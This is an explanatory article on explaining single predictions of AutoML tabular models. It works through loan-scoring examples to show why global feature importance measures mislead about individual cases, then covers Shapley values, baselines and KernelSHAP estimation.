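# Explaining single predictions in automated machine learning, and why global feature importance is not enough

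## What automated machine learning builds, and who asks for an explanation

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that builds predictive models from data with little human design. The user supplies a table of past cases with known outcomes. The software prepares the columns, trains many candidate models, and selects or combines the best ones to predict the outcomes of new cases. Most AutoML works on tabular data, such as spreadsheets and database tables. Models trained on such data now inform decisions about loans, medical care and child welfare.

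Many AutoML tools summarise a finished model by ranking the columns that most affect its predictions across a whole dataset. A refused loan applicant cannot tell from this ranking why she got her score, and neither can the loan officer who has to defend the refusal.

### One loan table, from raw columns to a score

Suppose a lender has a table of 20,000 past loans. Each row describes one borrower: yearly income, existing debt, late payments in the last two years, type of employment, the date of the oldest credit account, the number of the branch that took the application, the currency, and a free-text note on the purpose of the loan. These input columns are called features. A final column, the label, records whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. Real tables can be much longer. *CredWise* (2026), an academic prototype for credit-risk assessment, uses one with 1,345,310 loans and 18 features.

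The lender's analyst has few decisions to make. According to the documentation of *H2O AutoML*, an open-source tool, the user specifies the dataset and the column to predict, and may limit the running time or the number of models. If the user sets neither limit, the run stops after an hour. The user can also exclude columns or types of model and choose the metric, the performance measure the tool uses to rank its models, and all other settings have defaults.

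The software first works out what each column contains. AutoGluon, another open-source tool, publishes its rules for this step, which would treat the loan table as follows.

| Column in the loan table | What AutoGluon does with it by default |
|---|---|
| Income, debt, late payments | Passes the numbers through unchanged |
| Type of employment | Treats each value as a category and gives it an integer code |
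| Date of oldest credit account | Turns it into five features: the date as one large number, plus year, month, day and day of the week |
| Purpose of the loan | Makes a column for each word, plus counts such as the number of characters |
| Branch number | Treats it as a quantity, unless the user marks it as a category |
| Currency, the same in every row | Drops the column |

A raw feature is a column as the user supplied it, and an engineered feature is a column that the software computed from raw features. For example, the lender supplied the account date, and the model receives the weekday computed from it.

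These rules are sensible on average but can go wrong on a particular table. AutoGluon does not test whether a column of numbers is really a set of codes, so it may treat branch numbers as quantities, even though branch 40 is not twice branch 20. It also fails to recognise dates in a purely numeric format such as 20210530. It leaves missing numbers and categories for the models to handle, but replaces a missing date with the average of all the valid ones. A borrower with no earlier account would therefore enter the model with a credit history of average length. Some tools, such as the AutoML product from the data-platform company Databricks, let the user choose how to fill missing values in each column.

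The software then holds back some rows, trains a range of models on the rest, and compares the models on the held-back rows. It also tunes the models by trying different values for the settings that govern how they learn. For one family of tree-based models, for instance, *H2O AutoML* draws the maximum tree depth from 5, 10, 15 and 20. The software ranks the trained models in a list called a leaderboard.

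AutoGluon documents a complete run from 31 October 2026 on a table much like the lender's: 1,000 people from a census, 14 features, and a label that records whether each person earned more than $50,000. The tool trained on 800 rows and kept 200 for validation. It fitted eleven models and combined four of them into a twelfth, all in under fifteen seconds. The combined model and its four members came out like this:

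| Model | Accuracy on 200 validation rows | Accuracy on 9,769 new rows | Weight in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble | 0.875 | 0.8528 | – |
| CatBoost | 0.860 | 0.8529 | 1/3 |
| XGBoost | 0.860 | 0.8458 | 1/6 |
| Random forest | 0.840 | 0.8400 | 1/6 |
| Extra trees | 0.820 | 0.8294 | 1/3 |

All four members consist of decision trees. CatBoost and XGBoost grow their trees in sequence, so that each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Random forest and extra trees average many trees grown independently.

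The model at the top is a stacked ensemble, a model that takes the predictions of several base models as its inputs. In this run it is simply a weighted average. Suppose that the lender's run ended with the same weights, and that the four models put a new applicant's chance of default at 0.21 (CatBoost), 0.36 (extra trees), 0.30 (random forest) and 0.24 (XGBoost). Her score is then

0.21 × 1/3 + 0.36 × 1/3 + 0.30 × 1/6 + 0.24 × 1/6 = 0.28.

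If the lender refuses everyone above 0.25, it refuses her.

Stacks can be more elaborate. *H2O AutoML* trains a second model to learn the weights, and builds one ensemble from all the base models and a smaller one from the best model of each type. *AutoGluon-Tabular* (Erickson, Mueller and colleagues, 2020) describes stacking in several layers, where one layer's predictions become inputs to the next.

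The census run also shows that an automatic choice can rest on a very small difference. On 200 validation rows, the ensemble classified three more people correctly than CatBoost did, and on the new rows that lead vanished. Extra trees, which carries a third of the ensemble's weight, had the lowest accuracy of all twelve models on the new rows. Such a model can still be useful, since an ensemble generally gains from members that differ from one another, but few users would have picked that combination by hand. AutoGluon nonetheless predicts with the ensemble unless the user names another model. A teaching text from MIDAS on AI in research suggests that a single model that performs almost as well as the ensemble may be the better choice when interpretability matters more than a small gain in performance. If the lender took that advice and chose CatBoost, CatBoost would be the deployed model,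 meaning the model whose output the lender uses in the decision. The same applicant would then have a score of 0.21 and would get her loan.

### The global question and the local question

People ask two questions about a finished model. The global question is which features the model relies on overall. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, gives the credit-scoring example of how much weight yearly income carries across all cases. The usual answer is global feature importance, which gives each feature one score summarising its role over a whole dataset. In the lender's model, income might come first and the branch number last.

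A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as the score the model gave this applicant. Many local explanations consist of attributions, signed numbers that each give one feature's share of the difference between the prediction and a baseline. The baseline is a reference case or population. For example, if the baseline is the model's average score for past applicants, 0.10, the refused applicant's score of 0.28 is 0.18 above it. An explanation might attribute +0.13 to her three late payments, +0.07 to the short history of her oldest account and −0.02 to her income. Income ranks first globally, but in her case it counted slightly in her favour.

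A counterfactual explanation is a local explanation that describes a changed version of the case that would have received a different prediction. For example, with one late payment instead of three, the applicant would have scored 0.19 and the lender would have approved the loan. Even if true, this may be of little use to her, because she cannot undo a late payment. Recourse is a change that a person can make to obtain a different decision. In Górski's example, someone can hardly become younger but might be able to cancel some credit cards.

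Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021) note in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* that anyone who can interpret a whole model can, in principle, explain any single prediction it makes. This works for a short formula or a small decision tree. But nobody can understand an ensemble of several hundred trees in that way, and a ranking of its features gives much less than an understanding of the whole model.

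### Three people who ask about one score

One person who asks for an explanation is the builder, who ran the AutoML tool and answers for the model. Builders ask about a single prediction when it looks wrong, for example when an applicant with a high income and no debt scores 0.60. They need to know whether the score reflects a real pattern in past loans or a fault in how the data was prepared, such as a missing date replaced with an average one. To find out, the builder has to see the values that reached the model after the software transformed them, not just the original application form, and to know which of the base models pushed the score up.

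A caseworker or clinician deciding whether to follow a score is in a different position and usually has less time. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a county in Colorado where teams of child-welfare screeners decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. The county was introducing a model with 461 features, which estimated the likelihood that a child would leave home under a removal order within two years and converted it into a score from 1 to 20. The screeners spent five to ten minutes on a case, mostly on its details, and decided after one or two minutes of discussion. A score of 17 with no explanation is hard to use that quickly. If the team disagrees with the score, it needs to learn quickly whether the model used something the team missed, such as an old referral, or whether the team has information the model lacked.

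Doctors face a similar problem. According to *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025), a clinician who receives a high-risk alert has to understand the prediction well enough to decide whether to intervene. The useful detail is often specific. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) describe a doctor who wants to know whether, and how, a system accounted for drug contraindications. A doctor who learns that it ignored them has a reason to set its recommendation aside.

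The person the decision is about may also want an explanation. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) describes a scenario in which a bank refuses a loan to a retired woman and cites her credit score and financial history. She wants to know whether the reason was her age, her retirement or something else in her profile. She needs to know which facts about her affected the decision, whether the lender has them right, whether she can do anything about them, and whether she has grounds to contest the refusal. An explanation that cites the weekday on which she opened her first account would not help her, even if the model used it. In some places the law entitles her to an explanation.

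One explanation will rarely serve all three. The builder wants an explanation in terms of engineered features and base models, while the applicant wants one in terms of facts she would recognise from her application. She is also the easiest to forget, because she does not use the software. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, observe that people affected by such decisions often have little technical knowledge, and that explanations rarely address what they want to know. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* makes a similar point about hospitals, where an explanation designed around the clinician's needs can leave the patient with little or nothing.

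### Why AutoML widens the gap

In machine learning generally, people define the prediction task and collect the data, and an algorithm finds the decision rule. An analyst who builds a credit model by hand still chooses the features and the type of model, and can usually explain why the model includes the age of the oldest account. After an AutoML run, there may be nobody who can explain such choices. The lender's analyst chose a file, a label and perhaps a time limit, while the software derived the weekday feature and gave the extra-trees model a third of the vote. When a strange score turns up, the analyst therefore starts with almost as little idea of the reason as the loan officer.

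The analyst may also lack the training to inspect the model. *AutoML in The Wild* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes the intended users of AutoML as experts in other fields, such as marketing or business analysts, without much background in machine learning. *H2O AutoML* cites access for non-experts as one reason the tool exists. This access benefits a small lender or a clinic, which can build a model without hiring a specialist, but a specialist might have noticed that the model treats branch numbers as quantities.

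Such a user can easily pass on the ranking that the tool prints. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, describe this kind of hand-off, in which engineers deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have supplied a transparent rationale. The decision-makers then want to know how the prediction would change under some feasible intervention and whether they can trust the data behind it, neither of which they can learn from a ranked list.

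Newer tools leave even less for a person to choose. *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google Research model pretrained on synthetic tables. It takes the labelled rows of a new table as context and predicts the remaining rows in a single pass, without training on that table, and it outperforms tuned AutoML pipelines on a benchmark of 51 datasets. AutoGluon already includes similar pretrained models in the preset it recommends for users with a graphics processor. In one version of TabFM, a language model writes the feature engineering for each dataset, so a lender using that version could refuse an applicant partly because of a column that nobody on its staff had designed.

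## How global feature importance is computed, and why it cannot explain one prediction

The ranking that an AutoML tool prints usually comes from one of three calculations. A model small enough to check by hand shows how they work. Suppose a lender scores every applicant with the formula

risk = 0.10 + 0.30 D + 0.50 B,

where D is 1 for an applicant with high debt and 0 for anyone else, and B is 1 for an applicant with a recent bankruptcy and 0 for anyone else. Half of all applicants have high debt, 1% have a recent bankruptcy, and the two are independent. The average score is 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.50 × 0.01 = 0.255. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the recorded outcomes equal the model's scores, so that the model makes no errors.

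### Three ways to score a feature

Split gain applies to models made of decision trees. A tree divides the rows into smaller and smaller groups, using one feature at a time. At each step the software tries every feature and every cut point, and keeps the split that most reduces the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. That reduction is the gain. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, calculate it as

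½ × [ G₁²/(H₁ + λ) + G₂²/(H₂ + λ) − (G₁ + G₂)²/(H₁ + H₂ + λ) ] − γ.

The subscripts 1 and 2 mark the two groups the split creates. G and H are the slope and curvature of the loss, each summed over the rows in a group. The settings λ and γ penalize complicated trees. If the loss is half the squared error, a row's slope is its prediction minus its outcome, and H is the number of rows in the group.

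In an example with 1,000 applicants, λ and γ are zero and the model starts by predicting 0.255 for everyone. The 500 applicants without high debt have an average outcome of 0.105, so their G is 500 × (0.255 − 0.105) = 75, and G for the other 500 is −75. Splitting on debt therefore gains ½ × (75²/500 + 75²/500) = 11.25. Splitting both halves again on bankruptcy gains another 1.24 in total.

To score a feature, the software adds up the gains of all the splits that use it, across all the trees. XGBoost's *Feature importance* documentation gives the score as a share of the total, which here is 90% for debt. *Variable importance in Driverless AI*, the documentation of a commercial AutoML tool, describes a further step for ensembles, which is to multiply each model's scores by that model's weight.

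Permutation importance works for any kind of model. The software measures the model's performance on a table, shuffles one column so that each row receives a value from a random row, and measures the performance again. Because shuffling is random, it repeats this several times. The formula in scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* guide is

importance = s − (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K,

where s is the performance on the original table and s₁ to s_K are the results after each of K shuffles. According to AutoGluon's *feature_importance* documentation, that tool shuffles five times by default and uses up to 5,000 rows. It advises users to supply rows that the model did not train on, because overfitting biases the scores on training rows.

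In the lender's model, shuffling the debt column gives half of the applicants a wrong value. Each wrong value moves a score by 0.30, so the average squared error rises from zero to 0.5 × 0.30² = 0.045. Shuffling the bankruptcy column gives only 1.98% of applicants a wrong value. Each one moves a score by 0.50, so the error rises to 0.0198 × 0.50² = 0.00495. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) proves that, for a fitted additive formula like this one, the expected rise per row is twice the squared coefficient times the variance of the feature.

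The third measure, mean absolute attribution, starts from local explanations. In a model that only adds up terms, a feature's attribution is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. High debt therefore contributes 0.30 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.15 and its absence −0.15. A recent bankruptcy contributes +0.495 and its absence −0.005. The software removes the signs and averages over all rows:

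mean absolute attribution = (|φ₁| + |φ₂| + … + |φ_N|) / N,

where φ₁ to φ_N are the feature's attributions in the N rows. For debt the result is 0.15. For bankruptcy it is 0.01 × 0.495 + 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.0099, so debt takes about 94% of the total. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, observe that researchers increasingly rank features this way using SHAP, a family of attribution methods designed for single predictions.

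The three measures can disagree, and gain is the least dependable of them. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) compares two small trees that predict disease risk from fever and cough, with all four combinations equally common. In the first tree, the risk is 80 for people with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. The second adds 10 for anyone with a cough. Cough matters more in the second tree, yet its share of the gain falls from 67% to 44%. This happens because the later split has the larger gain in both trees, and the first tree splits on fever and then cough, while the second does the reverse. Permutation importance and mean absolute attribution both correctly rank cough first in the second tree. Importance scores based on a tree's splits also favour columns with many distinct values, according to scikit-learn's documentation.

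### Ana's refusal

Ana went bankrupt recently but does not have high debt. Her score is 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.60. The lender refuses everyone who scores above 0.25, so it refuses her. Her score is 0.345 above the average, because her bankruptcy adds 0.495 and her lack of high debt subtracts 0.15.

| Measure | High debt | Recent bankruptcy | Debt's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split gain (1,000 applicants) | 11.25 | 1.24 | 90% |
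| Permutation importance (rise in squared error) | 0.045 | 0.00495 | 90% |
| Mean absolute attribution | 0.15 | 0.0099 | 94% |
| Ana's own attributions | −0.15 | +0.495 | – |

All three measures rank debt first. A loan officer who relied on them would tell Ana that debt was the main reason for her refusal, even though her lack of debt lowered her score. Without the bankruptcy, she would have scored 0.10 and got the loan.

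The ranking misleads here partly because each measure sums or averages over many rows, so a large effect on a few people can produce the same importance as a small effect on everyone. A feature that moved every applicant's score by 0.0099 would tie with bankruptcy on mean absolute attribution. The measures also lose the direction of an effect. The gain formula squares its sums, shuffling adds to the error whether the scores move up or down, and mean absolute attribution drops the signs.

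Even if a ranking kept the signs, it would still be the same for every applicant. An applicant with high debt and no bankruptcy scores 0.40, and the lender refuses him too. He would receive the same ranking as Ana. It happens to fit his case, but nothing in the ranking shows that it fits his and not hers.

Real data contain many cases like Ana's. Lundberg and colleagues modelled the risk of death over 20 years for 9,932 people in a US health survey, and found that systolic blood pressure had a large effect only for a minority with high readings. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) repeated the analysis with 14,407 people and 79 features in *Explainable AI for Trees*. Many medical measurements made little difference to most people but greatly raised the predicted risk of a few with results far out of range. A doctor treating one of those few would learn little from the overall ranking.

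### Effects that cancel out in an average

To see the direction of an effect, analysts often draw a partial dependence plot. It shows the model's average prediction as one feature changes. For each value x of the feature, the software gives that value to every row, leaves the other columns alone, and averages the predictions:

partial dependence at x = (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_N(x)) / N,

where f₁(x) is the model's prediction for the first row with the feature set to x, and so on. In the lender's model this works well. The line for debt rises from 0.105 to 0.405, and the difference of 0.30 is the effect of debt on every applicant.

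A plot of average predicted risk against one feature can hide that feature's effect on individual predictions when the effect depends on another feature. Suppose a lender uses the formula risk = 0.5 + 0.3 A G, where A is +1 for a long loan and −1 for a short one, and G is +1 for an irregular income and −1 for a regular one. All four combinations are equally common. With a long loan, the risk is 0.8 for someone with an irregular income and 0.2 for someone with a regular one. With a short loan, these risks are reversed. The average risk is 0.5 for both loan lengths, so the plot is flat, although switching from a long loan to a short one would lower the risk by 0.6 for applicants with irregular incomes and raise it by 0.6 for those with regular incomes.

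Shuffling loan length raises the squared error by 0.18, so this importance score does detect the feature. But it can't show the direction of the feature's effect, because the direction differs between people. Gain can miss the feature entirely. If a tree split first on loan length, that split would produce no gain, and income would get all of the gain even though the formula treats the two features alike.

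*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposed individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots to deal with this problem. An ICE plot shows a separate curve for each row, and the partial dependence line is the average of these curves. For the second lender, half the curves would rise from 0.2 to 0.8 and half would fall from 0.8 to 0.2.

Goldstein and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 simulated rows in which a feature strongly raised the outcome for about half the rows and strongly lowered it for the rest. The fitted model's partial dependence line was almost flat, while its ICE curves clearly rose or fell. They found a milder version of this in data on house prices in Boston neighbourhoods. The age of the homes made little difference to the predicted price on average, but predictions tended to rise with age in neighbourhoods where homes had many rooms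 and to fall with age where they had few.

An ICE curve does concern one person. Ana's curve for bankruptcy would show her score falling from 0.60 to 0.10 if the bankruptcy were absent. But each curve varies only one feature, so a set of them does not divide her score among the features. The curves can also include combinations of feature values that do not exist in the data. In simulations by Hooker and Mentch, the ICE curves of neural networks differed greatly from the true relationship when two features were highly correlated.

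### Other summaries of the same attributions

Averaging is only one way to turn many local attributions into a score for each feature. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, a study from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, compared the mean absolute value with three alternatives:

- the range, which is the gap between a feature's highest and lowest attribution in the data
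- the typical range, which is the gap between the 95th and 5th percentiles and so leaves out extreme cases
- the frequency in the top three, which is the share of rows where the feature has one of the three largest attributions, ignoring signs.

They applied all four to a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns at least $50,000. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had unusually high losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value (0.73), yet it was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a much lower mean absolute value (0.43) but were among the top three for 34% of people.

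The first lender's model gives a similar result. Bankruptcy ranks above debt by range, at 0.50 against 0.30. Its typical range is zero, because 99% of applicants have the same small attribution for it. Debt has the larger attribution for those applicants. So only the range would draw attention to bankruptcy, and a loan officer still could not tell from it that Ana was one of the people affected.

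Okeson and colleagues also interviewed ten developers who used such tools. All ten used the ranking by mean absolute value, although some knew that it could hide rare but influential features. Seven of them then examined a model, first with the standard ranking and then with all four. The extra rankings made them less certain of what the model had learned, and five used or suggested using disagreements between rankings to find new insights or bugs. One participant noticed a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which probably meant missing or mistyped values. They mainly complained that comparing rankings takes time. The study cannot establish that four rankings lead to better conclusions, because only seven people took part in the comparison and all saw the standard ranking first, but it suggests that one ranking makes experienced users overconfident.

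### How correlated columns distort the scores

Correlation between columns can make important features look unimportant. scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* tutorial trains a random forest on breast-cancer data in which many columns carry nearly the same information. The forest classifies 97% of new cases correctly, but shuffling any single column lowers its accuracy by at most 0.012, because the forest can use the other columns instead. AutoML tools also create correlated columns, for instance when they turn a date into both a large number and a year.

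One remedy is to group the correlated columns and keep one from each group. In the tutorial, the forest retrained on the reduced table is still 97% accurate, and its importance scores become meaningful. AutoGluon can also shuffle several columns together and give the group a single score.

Correlation can also make features look too important, because shuffling produces rows that could not exist. As Hooker and Mentch point out, shuffling a pregnancy column in a table that also records sex makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men. It was not trained on any such people, so its predictions for them can be far off, and these errors add to the importance score for pregnancy.

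One simulation tested how correlation affects importance scores, using ten features with known effects. Two of the features were closely correlated and had the same true effect as three others. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above those three, and often above a feature whose true effect was 20% larger. Linear models ranked them in the right order. Correlation can push a score up or down, depending on the model and on whether the correlated features have effects of their own or duplicate one another.

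One method in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) converts the columns to a common bell-shaped scale, predicts the column being tested from all the others, and shuffles only the part that the prediction misses. This keeps the new rows close to the real ones, but the resulting score measures only the information that no other column contains.

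A column can be important to a model even if it has no connection to the outcome. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a good model may use age to correct the blood pressure reading. Permutation importance, partial dependence and SHAP can then all assign importance to age. A reviewer who saw age high in the ranking might wrongly conclude that the model treats older people as more likely to have the disease.

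### What global importance is good for

Global importance is well suited to questions about a whole dataset or model. For example, it can help reveal a leak, which is information in the data that will not be available when the model makes real predictions. Suppose the lender's table included the date of the first call from a debt collector. Only borrowers who had already fallen behind would have one, so the model would look extremely accurate in testing but be useless for new applicants. In its guide to *Data leakage*, the AutoML vendor Qlik tells users to be suspicious if one feature is far more important than the rest.

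Driverless AI partly automates this check. According to *Data leakage and shift detection in Driverless AI*, the tool takes the most important features, builds a simple model on each one alone, and reports any that predict the outcome suspiciously well. An importance ranking exposed leakage in an early version of *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring water quality and detecting attacks. The columns used to define the labels, and altered copies of those columns, held 99.7% of the total importance. The model was mostly reconstructing the labelling rule, a fault that its accuracy had not shown.

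A ranking also helps people review a model as a whole. The developers whom Okeson and colleagues interviewed used it to check that the main features were reasonable and to decide which to study more closely. The same kind of summary can help after a model goes into use. Lundberg and colleagues simulated three years of using a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take, and swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through. The model's overall error did not reveal the swap, but a plot of how much one room's column added to the error over time showed clearly when it began. The method also uncovered a real, temporary fault in the hospital's electronic records.

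A third use is to remove columns that do not help. In AutoGluon, a negative permutation score means the model did better with the column shuffled, so the column is probably harmful. AutoGluon also reports a p-value for each feature to help users distinguish a real contribution from chance.

A feature with a low score may still be useful. According to the documentation for ELI5, a library for inspecting models, several correlated columns can all score low, so dropping everything below a threshold may lose useful information that they share. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a model whose output depends on a feature even though the feature's SHAP value is zero for every possible row of real data. This can happen because SHAP also runs the model on combinations of values that never occur. They propose shuffling every column separately before computing the SHAP values, and prove that a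 feature with a small average on the shuffled table has little effect on the predictions and can be dropped.

Dropping a feature that matters little on average can still change the outcome for one person. If the first lender removed the bankruptcy column and refitted its model, the average squared error would rise by about 0.0025, but Ana's score would fall from 0.60 to 0.105 and the lender would approve her loan.

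## How a single prediction is divided among its features

Ana's score was easy to divide because the lender's formula only adds terms, so a bankruptcy adds 0.50 regardless of the applicant's debt. AutoML tools rarely build models that simple. In an ensemble of trees, the effect of one feature usually depends on the others, so there are several defensible ways to divide a score.

Suppose a third lender's model has two features, a recent late payment and a short credit history, and produces these scores:

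| | No late payment | Late payment |
|---|---|---|
| Long history | f(0,0) = 0.10 | f(1,0) = 0.20 |
| Short history | f(0,1) = 0.30 | f(1,1) = 0.80 |

Ben has a late payment and a short history. His score is 0.80, and this lender also refuses everyone above 0.25. An applicant with neither problem scores 0.10, so the difference to divide between Ben's two features is 0.70. If we start from 0.10 and add the features one at a time, the late payment raises the score by 0.10 if it comes first and by 0.50 if it comes second. The short history raises it by 0.20 if it comes first and by 0.60 if it comes second.

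### Averaging over every order

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the earnings of a group when each member's contribution depends on who else has joined. His solution, the Shapley value, averages each member's contribution over all the orders in which the group could form. For Ben, the features are the members and the rise in his score is the earnings:

late payment = (0.10 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.30

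short history = (0.60 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.40

The shares add up to 0.70. For a model with p features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every coalition S, meaning any set of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the model's score when only the features in S have the applicant's values. The first bracket is the coalition's weight, which is the fraction of all feature orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features, each coalition has a weight of 1/2. With three, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one, and 1/3 for the coalition of both other features.

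Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out the four axioms behind the formula:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the score with all features present minus the score with none.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every coalition get the same share.
- Dummy: a feature that makes no difference to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if a model is the sum of two others, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

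Shapley proved that no other formula satisfies all four axioms, and Ben's score shows why. His extra 0.70 has three parts: 0.10 that comes with any late payment, 0.20 that comes with any short history, and 0.40 that appears only when an applicant has both. The 0.10 belongs entirely to the late payment and the 0.20 to the short history, by the dummy and efficiency axioms. The two features split the 0.40 equally, by symmetry. Linearity allows the parts to be added, so the late payment's share is 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 and the short history's is 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. The equal split is a consistent convention, but nothing in the lender's model makes half of the joint effect attributable to the late payment.

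Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and reached the same formula from three properties. Local accuracy means that the baseline score and the shares add up to the prediction. Missingness means that an absent feature gets no share. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much to every coalition as before, its share does not fall. Split gain is not consistent, so cough could lose importance in the fever-and-cough trees even though the model had come to depend on it more.

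These proofs don't specify how to choose v(S), the score of a coalition. A model needs a value in every column, so someone has to decide what to put in place of the absent features. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that researchers have done this in many ways, with very different results. Two products can therefore report different Shapley values for the same applicant, even if neither contains an error.

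### Changing one feature at a time

A simpler method resets one of Ben's two features to the baseline, keeps the other, and credits the reset feature with the drop in his score. Without the late payment he would score 0.30, so the late payment gets 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. With a long history he would score 0.20, so the short history gets 0.60. These figures add up to 1.10, although his score is only 0.70 above the baseline. The total is too high because both figures include the whole joint effect of 0.40, which disappears when either feature is reset.

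The figures still correctly show what would happen if one feature changed. With a long history, Ben's score would be 0.20 and the lender would approve his loan. Shapley values do not predict the effect of such a change, because each one is an average over several comparisons. Subtracting the history's Shapley value from Ben's score leaves 0.40, which is well above the cutoff and could wrongly suggest that the lender would still reject him.

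Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) makes the same kind of comparison with a model's errors instead of its scores. Carrillo and colleagues describe it as comparing the prediction error with and without one feature, or covariate. Usually the analyst refits the model without that column. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines a similar score for a whole dataset as the predictive value of all the features minus the predictive value of all but one. Ben's 0.50 and 0.60 are similar differences, each the full score minus the score with one feature reset. However, a LOCO score measures how much worse the predictions become without a column, and a column that improves predictions overall may have either raised or lowered Ben's score.

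Removing one feature at a time can also give too little credit. Suppose either problem alone were enough to raise Ben's score from 0.10 to 0.80. Resetting only one would leave his score at 0.80, so both would get zero credit. Shapley values would split the 0.70 increase equally, giving each problem 0.35. LOCO and permutation importance have the same difficulty with columns that carry the same information.

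Such methods are still used because they need little computation. According to Oracle's *Explainability* documentation for its AutoML library, AutoMLx, the default method for explaining a single prediction measures each feature independently of the others, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of features. Shapley values are an optional setting. A user who kept the default and expected the figures to add up to the difference from a baseline could be puzzled by a case like Ben's.

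### Who the applicant is compared with

Ben's shares also depend on the baseline. Suppose the lender compares him with an applicant who also has a late payment but has a long history, and so scores 0.20. Because the two applicants differ only in the length of their histories, Ben's short history gets the whole difference of 0.60 and his late payment gets zero.

The zero means that late payments cannot explain why Ben scored higher than someone who also had one, though the model may still use them. Sarpong and Commey give a similar example, a model that multiplies its two inputs. When both inputs are 1, the shares are ½ and ½ against a baseline of (0,0), but 0 and 1 against a baseline of (1,0).

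When the baseline is a group of people, the software compares the applicant with each of them and averages each feature's shares. If half the group are like the applicant who scores 0.10 and half like the one who scores 0.20, the late payment gets (0.30 + 0) / 2 = 0.15 and the short history gets (0.40 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.50.

| Comparison for Ben | Late payment | Short history | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
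| Shapley values, baseline (0,0) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| One feature at a time, reset to (0,0) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Shapley values, baseline (1,0) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Shapley values, half the group (0,0) and half (1,0) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

If Ben wants to know why the lender refused him and approved others, the natural baseline is the approved applicants. An average over all applicants would include many others the lender refused. A builder investigating an odd score may learn more by comparing the applicant with similar applicants who received ordinary scores.

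Some tools let the user choose the baseline. H2O's *Predict feature contributions* documentation gives an example that explains predictions for prostate patients by comparing them only with patients over 75. Google Cloud's *Feature attributions for classification and regression* warns that attributions and their interpretation may change significantly with the baseline, and advises users to pick one that suits their question. An explanation is incomplete without its baseline, because the reader cannot tell what the shares add up to.

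### Computing Shapley values for many features

A model with p features has 2^p coalitions. Two features form four, the 14 features in the census table form 16,384, and 20 features form 1,048,576. For the child-welfare model with 461 features, the number has 139 digits. The software may also need many predictions for each coalition. If it fills in the absent features from 100 past applicants, explaining one prediction with 20 features takes about 105 million runs of the model. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at around 20 features.

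The simplest shortcut is **sampling**, which tries some of the orders instead of all of them. It needs only the applicant's row, a baseline and a way to get predictions from the model. The software puts the features in a random order, starts from a baseline row and replaces its values with the applicant's one by one in that order, recording how much the score changes each time. It repeats this for many random orders and averages the changes for each feature.

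Each order takes p + 1 predictions, so 1,000 orders for the 461-feature model would take 462,000 predictions. The typical error halves when the number of orders quadruples. In Ben's case, a single order gives the late payment either 0.10 or 0.50. The average over 100 random orders would typically be within about 0.02 of the true 0.30. Google Cloud uses this method for tabular models and lets users raise the number of orders, which it calls paths.

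**KernelSHAP.** Lundberg and Lee's method also works with any model, but estimates all the shares together. Its inputs are the applicant's row, a set of background rows, the model's prediction function and a limit on the number of coalitions. It proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a number of coalitions.
2. For each one, build rows in which the features in the coalition have the applicant's values and the others have values from the background rows. Average the model's predictions for these rows.
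3. Give each coalition the weight (p − 1) / [C(p, |S|) × |S| × (p − |S|)], where C(p, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the averages from which features are present. Require it to match the baseline score when no features are present and the applicant's score when all are.
5. Report the coefficients as the shares.

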